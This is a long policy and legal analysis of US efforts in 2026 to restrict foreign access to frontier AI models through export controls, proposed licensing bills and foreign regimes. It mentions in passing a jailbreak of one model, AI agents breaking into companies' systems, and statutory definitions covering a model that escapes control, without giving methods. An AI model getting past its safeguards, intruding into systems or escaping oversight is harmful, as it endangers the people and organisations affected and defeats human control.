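Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for "specific exports" of any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The risk can be either that the item will be used to develop, run or repair listed military equipment, or that it will end up with a military-intelligence body, such as Russia's GRU.

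The risk of a forbidden user is enough under the regulation, so the letter did not have to explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, though Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* criticises it for not doing so. Lutnick described that risk when he wrote that officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He applied the same test when he withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

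A worldwide licence requirement is harder to justify when the risk comes from a handful of countries. The government's best argument would be that a GRU officer can open an account through a front company anywhere and that Anthropic had no reliable way to tell, so every foreign sale carried some of the risk. But the GRU could just as easily use an American front company, and export law doesn't cover sales to Americans at home. Mayer Brown accepts that public facts about the models' offensive abilities support a finding of risk, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The requirement was also close to a ban, since BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

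Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes an is-informed letter almost exactly. But these controls apply only to technology that the government has already identified through a process that involves several departments and a period for public comment.

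Within a week, four House members from both parties questioned Lutnick about this in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice processes, what allowed it to skip them if it hadn't, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler later answered that the department's letter had no interagency review and needed none. That may be right under section 744.22, but it isn't under section 4817 unless an earlier identification already covers models of this kind.

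The government may not need both grounds. Cremean (2026), in a law-journal article on the 2018 act, argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. If a judge agreed, section 744.22 alone could be enough, provided that what Anthropic sells counts as an export.

### From chips to weights to the running model

Export control of AI began with hardware. A November 2023 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China and certain other countries, even if the chips go to an office elsewhere. The rule remains in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

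In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce extended the controls to models. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list as 4E091. It also told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if a customer headquartered in certain countries, or with a parent company there, wanted help training such a model. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) described the rule as the product of a broad interagency process, which Kessler could not claim for the June letter.

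The Diffusion Rule never took full effect. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with its main requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Officials said the rule would have stifled American innovation. It would have controlled who could receive a copy of a model's weights. Thirteen months later, the same administration went further with the June letter, which controlled who could use a model even though its weights stayed where they were.

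The government can still control model weights without 4E091, because Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the control list. But dropping 4E091 removed a published definition that developers could have used to know in advance which models the government cared about.

### Weights, outputs and API access

The legal argument is strongest for model weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says they fit export control best because they are the technology itself. If the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, emailed the weights to its customer in Toronto, that would plainly be an export. Giving them to a foreign researcher in California would probably be a deemed export. But API customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would not have affected their access.

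It would affect the developer's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government and, in the long run, make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad. The government seems to have seen the difficulty. Mayer Brown reports that the government's letter of 26 June exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of the approved partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

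Outputs are a promising target for export controls because the user certainly receives them, even if it is unclear whether the user ever receives the model. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of "technology" arguably covers some outputs. Suppose a user in Berlin asks Heron for working code to break into a power station's control system. If that code is information needed to develop or use a controlled item, the answer itself may be technology, and sending it to Berlin is an export. The definition would not cover a harmless answer such as a soup recipe.

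But this theory applies to individual answers, while Lutnick's letter covered all foreign use of the models. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the models but no outputs, and identified no controlled item that the outputs would help build. It adds that an answer the model has not yet written gives at most potential access to technology, which BIS has said is not a release. To justify banning all foreign use because of a few dangerous answers, the government has to argue that the developer's filters can't be trusted to stop them. The legal question then depends on the disputed facts about the Fable jailbreak. If the filters held, a blanket ban would have been hard to defend on this theory.

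The government's case is weakest for API access, which the June letter appeared to control. For 17 years, BIS has told companies that using software on someone else's server is not an export of that software. It gave this guidance in three advisory opinions, which answer questions from individual companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) found that a company renting out computing power ships no commodity, software or technology to its customer, so the service falls outside the Export Administration Regulations and the company doesn't have to ask about nationality. However, a US company needs a licence for any service that it knows will help someone make chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, or missiles in certain countries. This rule could already apply to an AI provider that knew a customer was using its model to build a biological weapon. It does not cover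 cyberattacks, or providers that don't know the customer's purpose.

In the 2011 opinion, BIS concluded that a cloud provider that let foreign IT staff maintain its servers was not making a deemed export of the customer data stored on them. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* notes that foreign staff may still need a licence to see other controlled technology. The opinion therefore gives little protection to a foreign researcher who works directly on a company's model weights.

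The third opinion covers the situation closest to the use of an AI model. In BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), a company asked about customers who use a program on a remote server without downloading it. BIS replied that the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software". An API works in much the same way. But BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context", which leaves room for the argument about outputs.

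Commerce could answer that a customer with access to a frontier model can copy it by distillation, as Anthropic itself accuses Chinese laboratories of doing. Harvard Law Review responds that the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. The comparison is fair but not decisive, because the regulation expressly excludes object code and has no such wording for answers from an AI model. Distillation could justify controls on customers who send millions of suspicious requests, but it hardly justifies requiring a licence for one Canadian engineer's question.

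The three opinions don't bind BIS permanently. Each depends on the facts that one company described, and BIS wasn't thinking of programs that can write attack code on request when it wrote them. But they were still on its website in June, and Mayer Brown says companies across the industry rely on them. BIS could withdraw them and publish a new interpretation. Instead, the June letter seemed to be based on a different rule that it didn't state. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. An Anthropic customer has sued, so the question is also before a court.

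### The Remote Access Security Act and the November chip rule

The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly add remote access by foreign persons to the activities that BIS can license and punish under the 2018 act. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version in December 2025 because existing law "does not explicitly address remote access", according to McCormick's office (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged passage on 25 June, and Mayer Brown described the legislation as pending on 30 June.

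Critics of the June letter see the bill as an admission that BIS lacked this power. Mayer Brown reasons that Congress would not be working on the power if BIS already had it. The inference is reasonable but limited, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 can't settle what Congress meant in 2018. Still, 369 House members voted to close what supporters called a loophole, and five months later the Commerce Department acted as though existing law already covered it.

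The bill covers remote access to controlled items, and its supporters mostly talk about chips in foreign data centres. Even if the bill passed, BIS would still have to establish that a frontier model is a controlled item and decide which users need a licence before applying the law to it.

In November 2026 the executive addressed remote use in a more conventional way. BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips, which it now calls "super intelligence" chips, and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. A Chinese company barred from buying a chip can rent one in a third country. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule addresses this by regulating the sale of the chips and the data centres that receive them. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their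 customers, including who owns them. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because Lutnick judged that chips there were more likely than normal to end up elsewhere.

As Johnson describes it, this approach doesn't depend on treating remote computing as an export, because the government attaches its conditions to a chip that physically crosses a border. It can't work the same way for Fable, because nothing controlled leaves Anthropic's servers when foreign customers use it, except perhaps some of the answers. The rule also differs from the June letter in form. It runs to 132 public pages, names the countries of concern and gives companies 90 days to get licences for pending sales. Yet Commerce issued it as an interim final rule, without inviting comments first, which shows that the executive can act quickly and still publish its terms.

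Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do something similar for models by publishing the technical features that worry it under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items it has not yet classified permanently. Developers would then know which features could bring a model under export controls, and officials would not have to wait for Congress. This seems better than the form of executive control the government used in June, although it would not resolve the dispute over API access.

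### Other powers

Sanctions law covers services more clearly than export law does. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury already bans the supply of some cloud-based services to Russia. But the act protects "informational materials", such as books and films, and an AI model's answers might qualify. This limit also applies to section 4817, one of the two grounds for the June letter, although Harvard Law Review treats it as a limit that the export regulations lack. Section 4817 forbids the Commerce Secretary from using it to control technology described in section 1702(b), which contains the protection for informational materials. If the answers qualify, that ground could also be open to challenge.

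The government can also use its position as a customer, writing conditions into contracts and refusing to buy from companies that reject them, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Such terms can also affect sales outside government. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites California's certification scheme for AI vendors, which applies only to companies selling to the state but may shape what other buyers expect.

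The supply-chain-risk designation is a harsher form of the same power. The Pentagon applied it to Anthropic in February 2026. Rozenshtein considers the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in mid-June. The designation can keep a company's models out of government work, but it doesn't stop foreigners from buying access to them. By June the government was treating Anthropic's models both as a danger to itself and as too valuable to let foreigners use.

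The designation also weakened the case for the export order. When the order came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling the company out. Officials may have had sound security reasons in June, but officials who act on secret evidence need the public's trust, and Hegseth made that harder to earn by treating the order as a victory over a rival.

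The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. President Biden also used it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs, under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The act could help the government get a model for itself or learn what a company is building, but it is much less suited to keeping a finished model from other people.

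### How a voluntary request becomes binding

Executive Order 14409 made government review of new models voluntary. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. Kessler replied that developers who skip the order's procedure now know that his agency has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models, S&P Global reported. A person familiar with the June events had told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House" and called the result a de facto licensing regime.

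A threat like this can work even if an order would be unlawful. In the Heron example, with invented figures, joining the review delays the launch by 30 days and costs the developer $2 million a day, or $60 million. If the developer declines, officials might issue an order after the launch, when customers already depend on the model. An 18-day shutdown at $20 million a day would cost $360 million. Joining therefore has the lower expected cost if the developer thinks the chance of an order is above one in six. The option to sue hardly changes this calculation, because a court might take longer than 18 days to decide and the customers would already have left.

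Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks before the letter, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion, according to News Times. It had to negotiate while its two best models were offline. Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, writing that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable was still under the order. A company in that position can decline a voluntary commitment only if it can withstand a longer shutdown.

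The threat of controls also remained after the order was withdrawn. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, the 30 June letter withdrawing the controls did not define when the government might reimpose them, and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. This vagueness is useful to the government because a developer that doesn't know what would trigger the controls will probably consult officials well before it risks doing so. Even if Heron's lawyers were confident of winning in court, they might still advise the company to agree to the review.

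## The case for a licensing system set by statute

Many critics of the June letter think the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. They object that no law specified what standard Anthropic's models had to meet, how soon officials had to decide, or where the company could appeal. They want Congress to set those rules in a statute and a regulator to apply them.

Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar system in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if they are badly designed. He would require a qualified outside tester to examine every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.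 The government could block or reverse a release only if the tests showed an unacceptable level of one of these risks, and the law would need safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly backed transparency laws, such as California's SB 53. Amodei feared that stricter rules, written before anyone understood the dangers, would create pointless work and miss the real risks. He says Claude Mythos Preview removed the doubt about whether such risks exist. Rozenshtein notes that the June letter was presumably not what Amodei had in mind, since Commerce stated no standard and acted on disputed facts while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to supply the standards and the process.

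### Favouritism under secret rules

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the political case. The think tank, a left-leaning critic of President Trump, accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to how much now depends on the president's good faith. It argues that under an unpublished framework, officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The president could hold back one company's model and release one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Officials could also secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of approval. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank has no evidence that any of them has happened, though outsiders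 would struggle to find out if one did.

Suppose Heron and a competing model get the same score on the government's cyber tests. Officials clear the competitor in a week and hold Heron for two months. They may have found a weakness in Heron's safeguards, or they may have disliked an interview its developer's chief executive gave. If the criteria are secret, the developer can't tell which. A published standard would let it compare the two cases, and a deadline would stop officials from refusing by never answering. If officials had to give written reasons, they couldn't later substitute a better explanation. An appeal would let someone who doesn't work for the president review those reasons. Honest officials would benefit too, because they currently can't show that they treated the two companies alike.

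People who dislike AI regulation have made a similar complaint. The R Street Institute said the June directive amounted to the mandatory preclearance that the president's own executive order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary scheme. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay published after the shutdown, opposes a proposal by Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, to license frontier models as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The administration had already backed away from that proposal. But the essay considers unexplained export orders worse, and asks Congress for clear standards, open procedures and civilian control.

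Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government can use emergency export controls and closed-door pressure, but has no standard way to evaluate a model and no milder remedies when it finds a problem. A statute could provide proportionate remedies, such as a fine, a deadline for repairs or a limit on one kind of customer.

### How approval works for medicines, aircraft and reactors

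A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States files its plan with the FDA and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. After the trials, usually in three phases, the company applies for permission to sell the drug. The statute lists the grounds for refusal, which include inadequate safety tests and a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works. The FDA aims to decide a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review. If the agency refuses, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court. If an approved drug proves to be an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend it at once and hold the hearing afterwards, as Joseph Califano did with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

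The FDA also restricts who may supply some drugs. Only certified pharmacies may dispense isotretinoin, an acne treatment that causes birth defects, and doctors and patients must enrol in a safety programme.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, then the manufacturer's production system, then each aircraft. Early in the process, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on which safety rules apply and which tests will show that the design meets them. A major change to the design needs a new approval. When a fault appears in service, the FAA can order airlines to inspect the aircraft, repair it or stop flying it.

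On the traditional route for nuclear power, a company needs a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it. The commission stations inspectors at the plant, and the operator must guard its nuclear material against theft.

Approval before training would most resemble the construction permit for a nuclear reactor. But engineers can predict quite well how a reactor will behave before it is built, while AI developers often learn what a model can do only by training it. Before training, a regulator could check the developer's security and testing plans but could hardly judge the finished model. The rule for drug trials may suit training better, since it would let the developer file a plan and go ahead unless the regulator objected by a deadline. Amodei reserves the nuclear comparison for later systems that might threaten humanity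 as a whole, and warns against regulating for them too early.

Publishing a model's weights should require approval in advance, as selling a drug does. The case for requiring it is stronger for weights, because the FDA can get a bad drug off pharmacy shelves but nobody can recall published weights.

Aviation regulation is a closer model for API access. A regulator could approve a version of an AI model, monitor its performance in use and order fixes, provided that the rules specified which updates need a fresh review. The controls on the acne drug isotretinoin resemble the developers' own access tiers, because both require the customer to qualify as well as the product.

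The tests themselves carry over less well from aircraft to AI models. Engineers understand the loads on an aircraft wing, but people keep finding new ways to jailbreak models. A model that passes its safety tests may be jailbroken a day later, so the regulator would still need the power to recall it. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy, Amodei writes that under a fixed list of requirements, rules that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. This suggests that Congress should set the procedure in the statute and let a regulator update the tests.

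In June the government used only one part of such a system. As a reader commenting on *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* observed, Anthropic faced an FDA's recall power without its approval process, which at least tells a company in advance what it has to prove.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill in the U.S. Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July with four House colleagues from both parties. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with state laws. The bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

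The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a rough measure of capability. A developer's duties grow with its size, measured over the previous three years.

| Class | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
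| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, hire an outside auditor every year, and register |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

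The bill requires a large developer to have a current registration statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and sets a penalty of $10,000 for each day of violation. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Registration is weaker than a licence, since the bill gives officials no power to reject a statement because of what a model can do.

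A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license "independent verification organizations", which would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and explain their methods. These verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. They would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, and would also cover models that the developer uses only internally. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether they are adequate.

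The FRONTIER Act licenses those who assess models, not the models themselves. A critical report does not by itself stop a release, although later regulations could require some corrections. Heron's developer could launch without anyone's approval, as long as it published its report and met its other duties.

Under a separate section on emergencies, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. "Imminent" means only that the risk is present or impending. A verifier that finds such a risk must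 tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

An order can cover training, deployment or internal use, in whole or in part. The Secretary could cut off particular customers, forbid particular uses or require a particular safeguard. Heron might stay available to hospitals while everyone else lost it, or return to general sale with a stricter filter. The bill thus allows the kind of selective access that the government improvised in June, but with a procedure:

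- The Secretary can start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
- The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, disclose the information behind the order and carry the burden of proof.
- A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it.
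- A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful.

If the bill had been law on 12 June, Commerce would have had to tell Anthropic what the danger was "with reasonable particularity", name any correction that would solve it and set the conditions for ending the order. Congress would have received a copy within three days. Anthropic would have had the explanation it said it lacked, but its models might not have returned any sooner. Even if it had asked for a hearing on the first day, the decision could have come as late as 12 July, and the models actually returned before then. If it had applied to have the order lifted, it would have received an answer by 26 June. Until Commerce issued a final order, a court could have heard only claims that the law was unconstitutional. The public might have learned little, because the bill requires Commerce to publish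 final orders but not provisional ones.

The Fable jailbreak probably would not have qualified. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic found that older models already on sale to the public could do the same things. Commerce could reply that the bill's separate exemption for public information does not cover anything that comes from another AI model.

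The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop officials from using export law instead, though perhaps not completely. Lutnick's letter relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different reason from catastrophic risk. Making improper orders unenforceable also does little when officials get their way by asking, as they did with GPT-5.6. The Secretary of Commerce, the same official who signed the June letter, would make the final decision. The Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary and have to consult them but could reject their advice, so favouritism would still be possible, though harder to hide.

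LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The House moved slowly on AI in general. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

### Other bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use this ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI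 models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reported that the bill applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and that defying an emergency shutdown order could cost them up to $20 million a day.

Lieu's office describes the trigger as systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", while Tom's Hardware writes that a deployed model must be causing it. Officials could act on a warning under the first reading, but would have to wait for damage under the second. Either way, the bill provides for an emergency stop, not a licence. It would also clash with the FRONTIER Act, which gives the power to a different department and overrides any other law that doesn't expressly refer to it. The Kill Switch Act has not become law. Lieu was still urging Congress to pass it in August, after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems, according to *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed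 this year* (2026).

An older Senate bill comes closer to requiring approval before release. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers of advanced systems would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. But a model that did badly in the tests could still be released unless Congress later passed a stricter law. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law either.

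The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much stricter than a licensing system. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development.

None of the three bipartisan bills requires developers to prove that a model is safe before selling it, as the FDA requires of drug makers. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Amodei's proposal because it combines outside assessment with a power to block. But Amodei would let the government block a model for "unacceptable" risk, a lower threshold than the Act's imminent catastrophe.

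### Powers already in law in Europe and China

The European Union has given its regulator a recall power in legislation. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, reduce a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are formally "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these powers start on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began.

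The Commission can first evaluate a model, through an API or by examining its source code, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk. It may then open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. Providers have a right to be heard and can challenge decisions in the EU's courts. They don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the system resembles the FAA's power over aircraft in service, but without prior certification. The process would probably be too slow for a case like Fable's, where officials wanted the model offline the same evening.

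Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before opening to the public any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The law calls this filing, but it works much like approval, because a service can't lawfully launch until the filing is complete. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. Companies don't need to file for models they use only internally.

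By the end of 2024 the agency had registered 302 services, which is some evidence that a government can check many services before release without halting an industry. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) similarly argue from the examples of China and Europe that the United States can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. But the Chinese tests focus on what a model says, especially political content, and a chatbot that avoids forbidden topics may still be good at writing attack code. The Chinese government also openly makes political conformity a condition of release, which is a warning for Americans who worry about secret content demands.

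### Free speech and due process

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes critics who called the June controls "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk." Critics could make the same objection to a licence for models.

The critics' best precedent is a 1999 ruling on encryption. A federal appeals court in California held that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing encryption source code, because programmers use code to express ideas. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A developer who publishes model weights could make a similar argument, though people cannot read billions of weights as they can read source code. API access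 looks more like the sale of a service, but its users could claim a right to receive the model's answers.

Defenders of licensing reply that the law would target what a model does, not what it expresses. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that code is speech but still upheld a ban on posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the ban was aimed at the program's function. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's answers count as anyone's speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of the case, that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. A rule against helping users make nerve gas therefore has a fair chance of surviving in court, while a rule about the political slant of answers would have almost none.

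In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film censorship because the censors didn't have to decide quickly, go to court themselves or prove their case there. If judges treated a model as expression, the FRONTIER Act would have trouble passing that test, because it keeps most challenges out of court for up to 45 days and then requires the developer to sue. If they treated the model as an ordinary product, the Act's timetable would probably be acceptable. In 1988, the Court let regulators suspend a bank official without a prior hearing, under a law that allowed up to 90 days for a hearing and decision.

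Any of these bills would give companies better due process than export law does. The 2018 export control act exempts decisions made under it from the normal requirements of public comment and court review. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't bring the usual claim that the agency acted arbitrarily. A licensing statute would also remove the objection that officials are stretching an old law to cover a question Congress never considered.

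### Delay, capture and expertise

Opponents of licensing can find some of their best evidence in Amodei's own essay. He writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, and fears that AI will overload the FDA with new medicines. Frontier models change much faster than drugs. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released its successors in June, so a ten-month review of the first model would still have been in its early months when the next ones were ready.

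Trials take up most of a drug's seven or eight years, and AI has no equivalent of that length. The law could also let a developer proceed if the regulator misses its deadline, as the FDA's 30-day rule does for trials. The FRONTIER Act avoids a queue by assessing companies continuously, but it would take a while to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first one becoming available. At the pace of 2026, several generations of models would come out in the meantime. The emergency power could be used sooner because it doesn't depend on those rules.

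Critics also suspect that large companies want regulation because they can afford it. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* suggests that the June shutdown might help the company by making formal licensing look moderate. Anthropic has an interest in the rules, but that doesn't make its proposal wrong. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, which limits the burden on smaller firms.

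A more serious worry is that under the bill, each of the largest developers chooses its own verifier and presumably pays it, so a strict verifier might lose business to a lenient one. The FAA, the agency Amodei takes as his model, took a similar risk when it delegated much of the safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The bill tries to prevent lenient verification by requiring verifiers to be independent and by making the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had warned the developer. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main deterrent would be the threat of losing the licence. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

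Regulatory capture is also possible without a statute, as the large developers' private comments on the unpublished framework show. A public rulemaking would at least put their lobbying on the record.

Finding enough experts may be the hardest problem. The people who know how to test frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and the government can't match their salaries. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers, which can pay more, but it requires them to be independent of the industry, which shrinks the pool of people they can hire. Congress has also been slow to expand the government's own testing staff. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to write CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The shortage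 would weaken any licensing system, but it is just as much of a problem for executive control. Commerce needed the same kind of experts when it had about a day to evaluate the Fable jailbreak.

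## The case for leaving access decisions to developers

The shortage of expert testers outside the AI companies is one reason to let developers decide who gets access to their most capable models. The best evidence for this position is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. No law or order stopped Anthropic from selling the model to anyone, but its own staff found out how well it could attack software, and the company chose to keep it off general sale.

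Once a model is in use, its developer is also well placed to notice misuse, because every API request passes through the servers that run the model. Suppose a firm has approval to test its own network with Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, and starts asking for ways into a power company's control system. Heron's developer can suspend the account within minutes. A regulator would probably first hear about the misuse from the developer.

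Developers can also change access in small steps. In June the government's order led Anthropic to cut off every Fable 5 user, and the government's request to OpenAI covered even the cheapest version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI decides model by model which customers get fewer refusals, and can change one setting without changing the others.

A company with automated identity checks might also be able to handle far more customers than officials can. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Officials approved about 20 organisations for GPT-5.6, one at a time, and could hardly handle hundreds of thousands that way.

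OpenAI's June objection to government screening as a "long-term default" was also about customers having to wait. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model", Axios reported. But OpenAI didn't ask officials to stay out altogether, and said it was working with them on "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to teiss. In July Altman said government testing was good as long as companies could understand the process, and that OpenAI had made changes during its talks with officials, Fortune (2026) reported. He didn't say what the changes were. If they made the model safer, OpenAI had missed something, as Anthropic did with the Fable jailbreak that researchers at Amazon found.

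The White House officially agrees that developers should decide. When the limits on GPT-5.6 ended, an official told Axios that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with the reports that officials were approving the companies' partner lists.

### Project Glasswing and the programme that replaced it

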